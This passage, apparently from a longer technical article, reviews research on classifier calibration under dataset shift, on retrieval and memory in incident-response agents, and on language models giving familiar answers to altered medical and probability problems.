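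If the error is too large, the simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number before softmax. Dividing by 2 would shrink a gap of 5 to 2.5 and lower confidence from 99.3% to 92.4%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this was often the most effective method.

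But engineers choose that number using familiar data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether the correction still works when the data change. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other effects at five intensities. In a large set of records of whether people clicked on online ads, they randomly replaced some category codes with new ones. Temperature scaling worked well for slight distortions, but calibration error rose sharply as the distortions became stronger.

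The study also tested ensembles, groups of networks that start from different random weights and average their probabilities. Ensembles benefit somewhat from underspecification because their networks can disagree. If two networks are each 99% confident in different causes, their average is close to an even split. Such disagreement can be more common on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 51% of photographs that showed the same kinds of objects in unusual settings.

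The table gives the median calibration error that Ovadia and colleagues measured across the altered versions of each dataset, in percentage points:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

Ensembles were clearly the best of these options for images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. For ad clicks, ensembles predicted better than a single network at most levels of change, but they were no better calibrated, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. Like the ad data, incident records contain names and codes that come and go, so they probably resemble that data more than they resemble photographs. The gains on images may not carry over to them.

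Those models are now old, but the problem persists in some recent ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pretrained image models and a simple baseline on satellite and aerial images, training a small classifier on top of each. On clear images, accuracy averaged 84% and calibration error was below 4 points. When they added simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 34% at the middle of five levels and 15% at the highest, where cloud covered the whole image. Low accuracy is to be expected under that much cloud, but confidence stayed far too high, with calibration errors between 32 and 82 points.

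Temperature scaling did not help. At the middle level of cloud, the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average error of 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Small ensembles helped somewhat at that level, though for one model they increased the error under the heaviest cloud. The members of each ensemble shared the same pretrained model and differed only in the classifier on top, which may have limited how much they could disagree.

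This matters for any system that passes its least confident cases to a person. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when the classifier declined to answer the 10% of cases it was least confident about. The improvement shrank toward zero as the images got worse, because the classifier was confident in many of its wrong answers. They suggest checking the model's internal activity for signs of change instead of relying on its confidence.

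In the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, their internal activity changed less when cloud or noise degraded an image. This may explain their overconfidence, because the classifier on top may have received little sign of the degradation. The evidence is only a correlation, and one of these models had stable internal activity without being especially overconfident.

### Do newer pretrained models solve the problem?

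The best evidence that classifiers don't always become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs comes from models with extensive pretraining. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues found that larger models and some newer designs kept their calibration better when images changed. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that three recent models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of these models, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4 points, mostly because its confidence was too low. The calibration error of these models fell as the researchers distorted the photographs.

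The same process can produce both this result and the satellite result, though they look like opposites. Changes in the data tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with 77% confidence, and a distortion lowers these figures to 70% and 69%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 1 because confidence falls only half as much as accuracy. A large enough change can make an underconfident model overconfident.

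Temperature scaling can remove that margin. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs from 9.4 points to 1.6, but it raised the error of EVA, another of the recent models, by 3.4 points under the strongest distortions. Tuning a model's confidence on familiar cases may therefore make that confidence less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

The newer models' advantage also depended on the subject. When Hekler and colleagues adapted some of them to medical images and then distorted pictures of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with the error rate, as it had in older models. They attribute the earlier robustness mainly to pretraining on vast numbers of similar images. If that's right, pretraining helps largely by making fewer inputs unfamiliar, so it will help least with a company's private systems or a new disease.

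Artificial distortions may not be a good guide to real changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as new medical scanners, different patients and different locations. Models that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated after the change than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of them were the best overall. This is consistent with the medical result from Hekler and colleagues, since a pretrained model can be better calibrated than one trained from scratch and still get worse when the data change.

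Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying temperature scaling to each member of an ensemble before averaging, because doing it afterward gives worse calibration on changed data. For a single model, it helps to mix unrelated images, about a tenth as many as the familiar ones, into the data used to set the correction. Their photographs of textures improved calibration even for medical scans. Adding unrelated images often did harm when they used ensembles.

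Improvements on changed data often made calibration worse on familiar data. Lehmann and colleagues found an extreme case with a Gaussian process, a classifier with built-in uncertainty about its own predictions. It roughly halved calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6 points to 10.8. Since most incidents are at least partly familiar, a designer who accepted that tradeoff would get worse calibration on most cases and better calibration on a few. In language models, the training method in *CALIBER* (2026) improved the calibration of stated confidence on some unfamiliar sets of questions but did not make it reliable.

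In nearly all of these tests, the right answer was one of the classifier's options, which is easier than facing a novel event. In one harder test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best, but even they were right less than 65% of the time when they gave an answer with at least 90% confidence. That figure depends on how many unknown bacteria are in the mixture. An ensemble also can't help when a new cause produces the same signals as an old one.

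## Why can looking up similar past incidents mislead?

A retrieval system has a flaw related to the closed-set problem, even though engineers can add a new cause to its archive as soon as they have resolved the incident. Its search always ranks some stored case as the most similar, even if none applies. The search also compares descriptions, which consist mostly of symptoms, while a responder needs a past case with the same cause.

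### How the search ranks past cases

Many of these systems, including the one in the GPT-4 study, search by embedding. The encoder turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system compares the new vector with each stored one by computing their cosine similarity. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The language model receives the *k* cases with the highest scores, where *k* is usually small, such as five.

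Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers with no plain meaning, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first number measures how much a description is about stuck mail, and the second how much it is about failed logins. An authentication service has become unreachable. So far the engineers have seen a lot of stuck mail and a few failed logins, so the new incident's vector is (4, 1). The archive holds three cases:

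| Symptoms in the stored case | Cause | Vector | Similarity to new incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck mail, some failed logins | Full disk | (3, 1) | 0.997 |
| Stuck mail | Invalid customer setting | (4, 0) | 0.97 |
| Failed logins, some stuck mail | Unreachable authentication service | (1, 4) | 0.47 |

The last score is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (√17 × √17), or 8/17. If *k* is 2, the language model receives the full-disk and customer-setting cases but not the one with the right cause, because last time the same fault showed up mainly as failed logins. If the system searches again after more logins fail and the vector becomes (2, 4), the right case ranks first with a score of 0.98.

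Designers can set a minimum score, so that the search can return fewer than *k* cases, or none. The retriever in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) ignores anything below 0.3. That cutoff would keep all three cases here, and a cutoff of 0.5 would remove only the right one. *PersistBench* (2026) tested cutoffs from 0 to 0.6 for assistants that remember facts about their users. Higher cutoffs reduced failures caused by irrelevant memories but increased failures on tasks where a memory would have helped.

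*Keep It InMind* (2026) points out that the search has to select relevant cases before it consults the language model, the only component with knowledge of the world. A capable model may know that mail servers depend on authentication, but that doesn't help if the search never retrieves the right case. Having the model read every stored case would avoid this, but the amount of computation would grow with the archive.

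Common ways of scoring diagnoses can hide the problem. *CloudIR-Bench* gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the five most similar past incidents, and the models' diagnoses became modestly but consistently closer in meaning to the engineers' accounts. These scores, like those in the GPT-4 study, measure resemblance, so the gains don't show that the models found the cause more often.

### Four kinds of memory on the same 200 incidents

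Li and colleagues at the University of Washington measured repairs rather than wording. They introduced one or more faults at a time into four applications and gave the same sequence of 200 incidents to four versions of an agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first version had no memory. The second used embeddings to retrieve the five most similar histories of past incidents. The third read summaries of the histories and chose which to search. The fourth, their Self-Defining Operator, stores playbooks and retrieves them with detectors, short pieces of code that each check for a particular fault.

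| Memory | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Histories retrieved by embedding | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Histories searched by the model | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks retrieved by detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

In the last column, the agent succeeded on about seven fewer incidents out of 200 with embedding retrieval than with no memory, and on about five more with the playbooks. Either difference could be due to chance, but the drop to 31.8% is far too large for that.

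The version that searched its own histories had more to read after every incident. It often launched helper agents, which repeated one another's checks. Li and colleagues examined its records and found that once an early match looked relevant, the agent spent too much effort on the hypothesis from that match, even when later evidence supported a different one. This is the Einstellung effect again, and it probably explains much of the fall in correct diagnoses.

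Embedding retrieval failed as the mail example suggests, by ranking incidents with similar symptoms above those with the same cause. As the archive grew, near-duplicates also took up more of the five places in the search results. But when a past incident didn't match the live system, the agent often ignored it and investigated from scratch, which may be why the damage was small.

The Self-Defining Operator differed from the other versions in both what it stored and how it searched. To separate the two, Li and colleagues gave three search methods the same set of playbooks. They used 30 incidents that repeated known faults and 30 with faults that no playbook covered:

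| Search method | Share of returned playbooks that were relevant | Share of relevant playbooks found | Novel incidents with a false match | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 8% | 40% | 100% | 64 seconds |
| Language model | 53% | 77% | 17% | 483 seconds |
| Detectors | 48% | 73% | 30% | 11 seconds |

The 100% was inevitable because the embedding search had no cutoff and always returned five playbooks. A cutoff would have lowered it. But the search also missed most of the relevant playbooks for the repeated faults, partly because the playbooks used general terms while the incidents involved concrete symptoms, so the two texts had little in common.

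Detectors did better because they test the state of the system instead of comparing texts. A detector can find a missing ConfigMap whichever service has failed as a result. But about half of the playbooks the detectors returned were irrelevant, mainly because several faults can produce the same symptom.

### When the agent can reject a match

A false match does no harm if the agent recognizes it. Detectors returned playbooks for nine of the 30 novel incidents, all of them wrong. The agent inspected them, discarded them and carried on. It solved 56.7% of all 30 incidents, the same share as the agent without memory, and took about as long. It correctly diagnosed 60%, compared with 63.3% without memory, a difference of one incident.

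The format of the playbooks helps explain this. Each one begins with instructions for deciding whether its fault is present, and many include scripts for inspecting the live system, so the agent gets a hypothesis and a way to test it. Even when the hypothesis is wrong, the agent learns something about the system by testing it. The agent used 17.7% more tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) on the median incident than it did without memory. It made up the time partly by writing more scripts, which let it run many commands at once. It wrote scripts in 83% of the novel incidents, compared with 53% for the agent without memory, and both its instructions and the examples in its playbooks encouraged this.

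This is good evidence that a bad match doesn't have to lead to a bad repair, but it comes from only nine false matches. Even if false matches misled the agent one time in ten, there would be a 39% chance of seeing no failures in nine matches. Matches were also easy to check in this setting, because an agent can look up whether a ConfigMap exists in seconds and without risk. A doctor often can't confirm a diagnosis before starting treatment, and Cruise's car had no procedure for checking whether someone was underneath it.

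### Histories built to mislead

An agent may have more trouble rejecting past experience that is accurate and on topic. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,050 conversations of 18 to 40 turns. Each conversation establishes a strategy, rule or belief, continues with some unrelated turns, and ends with a question for which the earlier lesson is wrong. Reviewers checked that the last question was clear and answerable on its own.

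In one case, the user and the model solve several puzzles in which they must make 24 from four given numbers. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are enough each time. The final puzzle has the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, and it needs a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Gemini 3 Flash found this when it saw only the final puzzle, but kept trying the four basic operations when the conversation included the earlier ones.

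In another case, closer to an emergency, the model recommends epinephrine for a child with a severe allergic reaction. The user replies with abuse, because this child has a rare condition that makes the drug fatal. The final question is about a different, healthy child who needs epinephrine after a bee sting, and the model does not recommend it. When the researchers removed the abuse from such histories but kept the medical facts, the share of correct answers rose from 66.4% to 91.1%.

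Across the whole test, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 85.2% without the histories and 60.7% with them. Four memory systems that compress the history or select from it scored between 54.7% and 71.2%. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 81.8% to 71.0% with the full histories and did slightly worse with the memory systems.

A control experiment showed that the trap, rather than the extra text, lowered the scores. In cases where the user moves on to a new task, Gemini scored 92.3% with no history, 94.4% with a history without a trap, and 31.1% with the trap. Even a quarter of the misleading history lowered the score to 36.0%. These scores combine correctness with format, relevance and efficiency, so some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but correctness alone still fell from 96.9% to 45.3%. These cases were harder than their category as a whole, in which Gemini scored 47.0% with the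 full history.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, AdaptiveMem, is an added instruction that tells the model how past context can mislead and asks it to answer the current question. On a sample of 200 cases, this raised Gemini's score by 11 to 15 points, depending on the memory system, and Qwen's by 3 to 4. It did not lower scores on a standard memory test. But Gemini with full histories gained 11.8 points, only about half of what it had lost when given those histories. The instruction also lists the four kinds of trap in the test, so it may help less with other kinds.

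The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test. Because every case is meant to mislead, the results show that accurate experience can do serious damage, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### How often experience does harm, and why

Past experience can make a system perform worse than it would with none, which researchers call negative transfer. This effect is easy to overestimate because agents are inconsistent even without memory. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) reran an agent without memory, and it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most of its earlier attempts. If they had added memory before the rerun, those failures might have looked like negative transfer.

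To find failures that memory probably did cause, they took 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one. It traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was right but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
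| The agent misused a valid item | 45 |
| The agent missed a better item | 28 |
| No visible link to memory | 171 |

Wrong lessons are common because the record of a past attempt usually shows whether it succeeded but not which step was responsible. If an engineer changes three settings, restarts a server and sees the service recover, the archive may record the wrong step as the fix. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a household task was finished, according to a stored rule, once an object sat next to a lit lamp, but the run that the rule came from contradicted this.

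A correct record can also go out of date. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent records of similar, successful household tasks in a text simulation. Its success rate fell from 72.4% to 20.1%. The records used an older command format than the one the agent needed. Correcting the format, which meant changing 19 of 877 lines, raised the success rate to 82.1%. A playbook that uses last year's command names could fail in the same way after a software update, and neither its similarity score nor its record of success would show the problem.

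In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found three main reasons why memories of past tasks sometimes made coding agents perform worse (negative transfer). Agents fixed on past tasks that were only superficially similar, applied good practices where they didn't fit, or ran checks learned from other tasks and wrongly concluded that their work was correct. The third mistake is particularly dangerous in incident response, because the search for a cause normally ends when a check passes.

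*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimates of how often all this happens in ordinary work. The researchers gave a coding agent memories of earlier work on the same software projects and tested five memory systems. On tasks the agent usually failed, the best memory system raised the success rate from 35.3% to 42.6%. On 50 tasks it usually solved, memory had little left to improve. It caused failures in 2.5% of runs on average when all the history was relevant, and in 3.7% after the researchers added unrelated work. The overall success rate on those tasks was 94.0% without memory, 94.9% with only relevant history, and 93.5% with unrelated work added. These differences are small for 50 tasks, but they suggest that memory helps most on problems the agent finds hard and can slightly hurt it on problems it already handles.

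The researchers also read the failed runs and found 115 in which memory had visibly shaped the mistake. The most common error was applying an old fix to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, often after the agent had found the right files. Memories whose assumptions didn't fit the current task caused the most trouble when all the history was relevant, so filtering out irrelevant cases would not have prevented those failures.

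### Which kinds of memory help

Stored procedures are most useful when incidents repeat closely. *Incident Memory* (2026) describes a system that extracted 39 playbooks from a real log of IT incidents. These covered 84.3% of the incidents held back for testing, though a playbook that covers an incident may not fix it. In a separate comparison, the system scored 0.985 out of 1 for keeping steps in the right order, compared with 0.661 for a language model that wrote its own playbooks.

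For less familiar problems, general lessons about how to work seem to transfer better than specific solutions. Kim and colleagues gave a coding agent memories from other kinds of programming task. Short general lessons raised its average score on six benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.0%, while full records of past work raised it only to 53.4%. Most of the benefit came from habits such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing the result, and 5.5% came from transferred algorithms. The scoring could hide some of the harm that memory did, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

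But general lessons lose detail, and the loss gets worse each time a model rewrites them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 keep notes on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes, and they supplied the correct solutions throughout. The model's accuracy on those same puzzles fell from 100% to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated its notes after every puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote notes on all the puzzles together. The fall looks steeper than it was because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had just solved, but accuracy also fell in a repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, from 58.5% to 38.5%.

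One reason is that rewriting tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, "Restart the server if memory use has jumped and no update is in progress" can become "restart the server". In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent that kept the original records scored 76.6%, while one that repeatedly rewrote its notes scored 43.2%.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues applied experience from one kind of task to another, where old commands were unlikely to fit, while Zhang and colleagues tested new problems of the same kind, where the details still mattered. An incident archive has to support both uses, which is a reason to keep the general lesson and the original record together.

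Lee and colleagues built such a memory, called WikiTrace. Each short lesson links to an explanation of why the original attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that attempt. The agent starts with the lessons and is meant to open the record if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. Across eight sets of tasks, including household simulations, customer service and the use of apps, the agent averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 with the same lessons but no links and 79.5 with no memory. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the links reduced failures from 6.5% to 4.5%. In 43% of the runs in which the agent opened a record, it changed its plan because of what it found.

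The links may not explain all of the improvement. The version without them also lacked the instruction to check doubtful lessons, and the agent with links did better even in runs where it opened none of them. That instruction may have helped by itself, as AdaptiveMem's did. WikiTrace also gives the agent every lesson at the start, which avoids the problem of searching a large archive but doesn't solve it.

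No search method has proved best everywhere. Having a language model read for matches easily beat embedding in the test with playbooks, but in Kim and colleagues' coding tasks, plain embedding scored 63.0%, while a version in which a model chose among the top 20 matches scored 59.8%. What the agent can do after the search seems to matter more. A past case is most likely to help if it states the conditions under which it applies, links to the original evidence and includes a quick, safe test for the agent to run before acting. Without such a test, even a case with a high similarity score offers only a guess about the cause.

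## Why do language models give the familiar answer to an altered case?

A language model can settle on a familiar answer even without an archive of past incidents, because its training text contained a vast number of typical cases. If someone changes the detail that decides such a case, the model often still gives the answer that fitted the original. Researchers compare this with the Einstellung effect, which psychologists first measured in people.

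### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure an exact amount of water with three jars. To get 100 units from jars holding 21, 127 and 3, they could fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 2 × 3). The same method solved all five practice problems.

Luchins followed these with problems that also had an easier solution. To get 18 units from jars of 15, 39 and 3, the practiced method works, but so does adding 15 and 3. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while nearly everyone in a control group used the short one. Luchins also included a problem that the practiced method could not solve, such as getting 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the answer is 28 − 3. Although the control group solved this problem easily, many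 of the people who had practiced called it insoluble, according to *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*. Their recent success with the long method kept them from trying a subtraction they could obviously do.

A conversation can have a similar effect on a language model, as the misleading histories in MemTrapBench showed. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on five coding problems, with 50 attempts at each. A Claude 4.6 model never reproduced a particular human-written solution on its own, but it did so in 213 of 250 attempts after a five-turn conversation that included it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's count rose only from 36 to 40. Copying a working solution is harmless, but models also copied mistakes. After two earlier turns containing errors, GPT-4.1's score on spatial reasoning fell from 45.6 to 16.6.

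One small study that stayed closer to Luchins's design found no such harm. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, gave GPT-4o and two Llama models sums with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, after sums without one. Accuracy mostly held steady or rose. But there were only six sums of each kind, and three of the twelve answers in the published key are wrong. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it scored four out of six on one set and five out of six on the other, which is what a perfect solver would score against that key. The sums may therefore have been too easy to show an effect.

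### What next-token training rewards

In the medical tests below, the habit probably comes from training, because the researchers don't first show the model other cases with the same familiar answer. At most, they show it worked examples from a general set of exam questions. A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

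Suppose "brain bleed" follows a certain set of symptoms in all but a small fraction ε of training passages, and some detail in the text always marks the exceptions. A model that ignores the detail can do no better than to predict a bleed with probability 1 − ε every time, which gives an average penalty of −(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln ε. A model that uses the detail could reduce this penalty to zero. If the exception occurs once in 100 passages, the possible improvement is 0.056. If it occurs once in 10,000, the improvement is only 0.001, so training does very little to make the model learn the detail.

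*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of this kind, drawing on earlier work about how models handle improbable text. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a model can handle a rare exception it hasn't read about if it has learned a general rule that covers it, and developers also train models to reach correct answers, not only to predict text. The researchers tested finished models without varying how they were trained, so their results are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

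### A patient with no brain

Kim and colleagues wrote mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar medical pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a lethargic patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Medical texts often link such drugs to bleeding in the brain, and one option fits that pattern. But the question also states that the patient has no brain, so that option must be wrong.

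GPT-4o argued that the patient's abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, made a bleed possible. Without a brain, though, the EEG could not have been normal, so it is no evidence of a bleed. The correct choice was to ask for more history, since the lethargy might be nothing new. (The logic is airtight for a bleed in the brain itself, but less so for one elsewhere inside the skull.)

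Just over half of the questions include an option to seek more information. In others, a test result is near the usual cutoff for treatment, but an added circumstance makes the cutoff inapplicable. In a question about a patient with amputated limbs, OpenAI's o1 recommended rechecking the blood pressure with a special forehead cuff, a device that does not exist.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The physicians had two hours for the test, or 72 seconds per question, so rushing may have caused some of their errors.

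The researchers also measured confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days so that the answers could vary. A model that chose the same option 14 of the 15 times would have a confidence of 93%. Even the best models were overconfident, and smaller ones were more so. Agreement among repeated answers is weak evidence that a model's answer reflects the decisive detail, because the same habit can produce the same mistake every time.

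DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same on the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong (51%) as on the whole test, so those questions were not especially hard for the model. This is a rough estimate from only 20 questions, but it suggests that the physicians and the model often failed for different reasons.

Those scores are now out of date. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same questions, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 61 models averaged 36.8%, compared with 78.4% on MedQA, a set of ordinary medical licensing exam questions. Many of the models were small, so the average is a poor guide to how the best ones perform. The top models score about 96% on Vals AI's *MedQA leaderboard*.

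The order of the options still affected some leading models' scores. Grok 4's score on mARC-QA varied by 11 points when Warner and colleagues shuffled the options, but by 2 when they repeated the test in a fixed order. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by 5 points with shuffling, compared with 3 and 2 points, respectively, in a fixed order.

### When one fact changes the diagnosis

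Models could also score low on odd questions because they lack the relevant knowledge. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by testing models on 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an ordinary case and a copy in which a change to the key evidence makes a different diagnosis correct.

One ordinary case describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He has had a collapsed lung before, and so has someone in his family. The correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The altered case replaces his earlier collapsed lung with a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot that has traveled to the lungs. Everything else is the same, including the family history. The model used for this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

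GPT-5 solved 54.3% of the ordinary cases. In 51.9% of the pairs where it did so, it gave the old diagnosis for the altered case, which Chen and colleagues call the bias trap rate. So out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 solved the ordinary case in about 54, and for the altered versions of those, it gave the old diagnosis in about 28, the correct new one in 16 and some other diagnosis in 10.

Both accuracy figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only records in which the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest rival differed by less than 0.5%. Most patients' diagnoses are not this close, so a hospital can't use the trap rate to estimate how often a model would make this mistake in practice. The near-ties also make the ordinary cases hard, which helps explain why GPT-5 solved only about half of them. But they don't explain the errors on the altered cases,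 where the new evidence was supposed to break the tie.

Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%. No physicians took the test, so there is no human trap rate for comparison.

The researchers used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen the cases, and kept a pair only if at least two of the three models agreed that the altered case supported the new diagnosis. When the same models had to find the diagnosis themselves, their trap rates were between 46% and 61%. They could probably recognize the right diagnosis more often than they could think of it, which may help explain their errors. However, a model may also agree too readily with a diagnosis that someone proposes.

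### Three ways to miss the evidence

Chen and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three types. In "blindness", the model's written reasoning never mentions the decisive evidence. In "underthinking", the model mentions the evidence but gives the usual diagnosis without working out what the evidence implies. In "overthinking", the model invents a reason why the evidence fits the wrong diagnosis.

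For GPT-5 the published shares are 35%, 43% and 22%. They add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all the errors, although the paper describes the last two as shares of the cases in which the model acknowledged the evidence. If that reading is right, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive evidence in nearly two-thirds of its mistakes, and making sure a model has read every fact would fix only about a third of them. GPT-5 sorted the errors, including its own, and human experts checked a sample.

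### Are stronger models more prone to it?

Chen and colleagues argue that larger, more capable models form stronger expectations and so find it harder to give up a first impression. Their own results only partly support this. In the table, the trap rate is a share of the ordinary cases that the model solved, and the other columns are shares of all pairs:

| Model | Ordinary case solved | Trap rate | Both cases solved |
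|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 11.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 66.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 54.2% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 11.4% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 36.7% | 3.2% |

The two models that solved the most ordinary cases have high trap rates. But Baichuan-M2-32B, a medium-sized medical model, has the highest, and Qwen3-14B had a higher trap rate than the much larger Qwen3-235B. Across all 15 models tested without an agent system, the correlation between solving ordinary cases and falling into the trap is about 0.5. Without the two weakest models, it drops to about 0.3. GPT-5 also solved both cases more often than any other model in this group.

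Some correlation would appear even if capability had nothing to do with it. Suppose a model always diagnoses a collapsed lung rather than a clot, whatever the patient's history. It will solve every ordinary case of a collapsed lung and fail every altered version, so the same habit raises both its accuracy on the ordinary cases and its failure rate on the altered ones.

### Auditing the evidence

The researchers' remedy is an agent that checks each possible diagnosis against the evidence. It first lists up to five likely diagnoses and, separately, summarizes the facts without interpreting them. It then searches medical sources for evidence that would distinguish the candidates. For each one, it asks what the patient's account should contain if that diagnosis were correct. If an expected finding is missing, the agent rereads the account, and if it still can't find it, the diagnosis loses points.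 The score is

S = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing findings,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each item counts. A language model makes the final choice using these scores, its first impressions and similar past cases.

For the young man with the altered history, the agent listed four matches for a clot in the lungs. For a collapsed lung, it listed two matches, one conflict (the earlier clot) and one missing finding (a scan showing the collapse). If all the weights were 1, the clot would score 4 and the collapsed lung would score 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

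The agent got the right answer, but some of its reasoning was poor. A past clot doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and the absence of a scan showing a collapse isn't evidence against one, because the account mentions no scans at all. A missing finding should count against a diagnosis only if the account would have mentioned that finding had it been present. Similarly, in a data center, a missing error message means little if the logging system was down.

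With Qwen3-32B as its base model, the full agent lowered the trap rate from 43.5% to 33.8% and raised the share of ordinary cases solved from 40.3% to 69.5%. The penalty for missing findings was one part of the agent, and the researchers didn't test it alone. The structured reasoning as a whole lowered the trap rate to 38.3%. The rest of the reduction came after the agent practiced on 853 training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes.

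The agent improved less on altered cases than one would expect from the trap rate. When it solved the ordinary case in a pair, it also diagnosed the altered one correctly about 35% of the time, compared with 29% for the base model. It solved both cases in only 24.2% of all pairs, though that was twice the base model's share.

### Disguised probability puzzles

The same kind of error appears in mathematics, where the correct answer is harder to dispute. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight recent models on discrete probability, each with and without explicit reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems where intuition tends to mislead. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the second set, at 84%.

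The models were nearly perfect on most of the classic puzzles, but average performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers changed the story and kept the mathematics the same. The true effect may be larger, because some of the stronger models still recognized the original puzzle.

In one case, the researchers altered a puzzle in a way that also changed its correct answer. The classic Monty Hall puzzle has a car behind one of three doors. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without a car. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In the altered version, two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, for which a billionaire will pay a fortune. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other two doors to reveal a sheep, choosing at random if both hide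 one, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep.

To find the best choice, consider how likely the host was to reveal the ordinary sheep in each case:

| Behind the contestant's door | Chance beforehand | Chance that the host reveals the ordinary sheep | Product | Chance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

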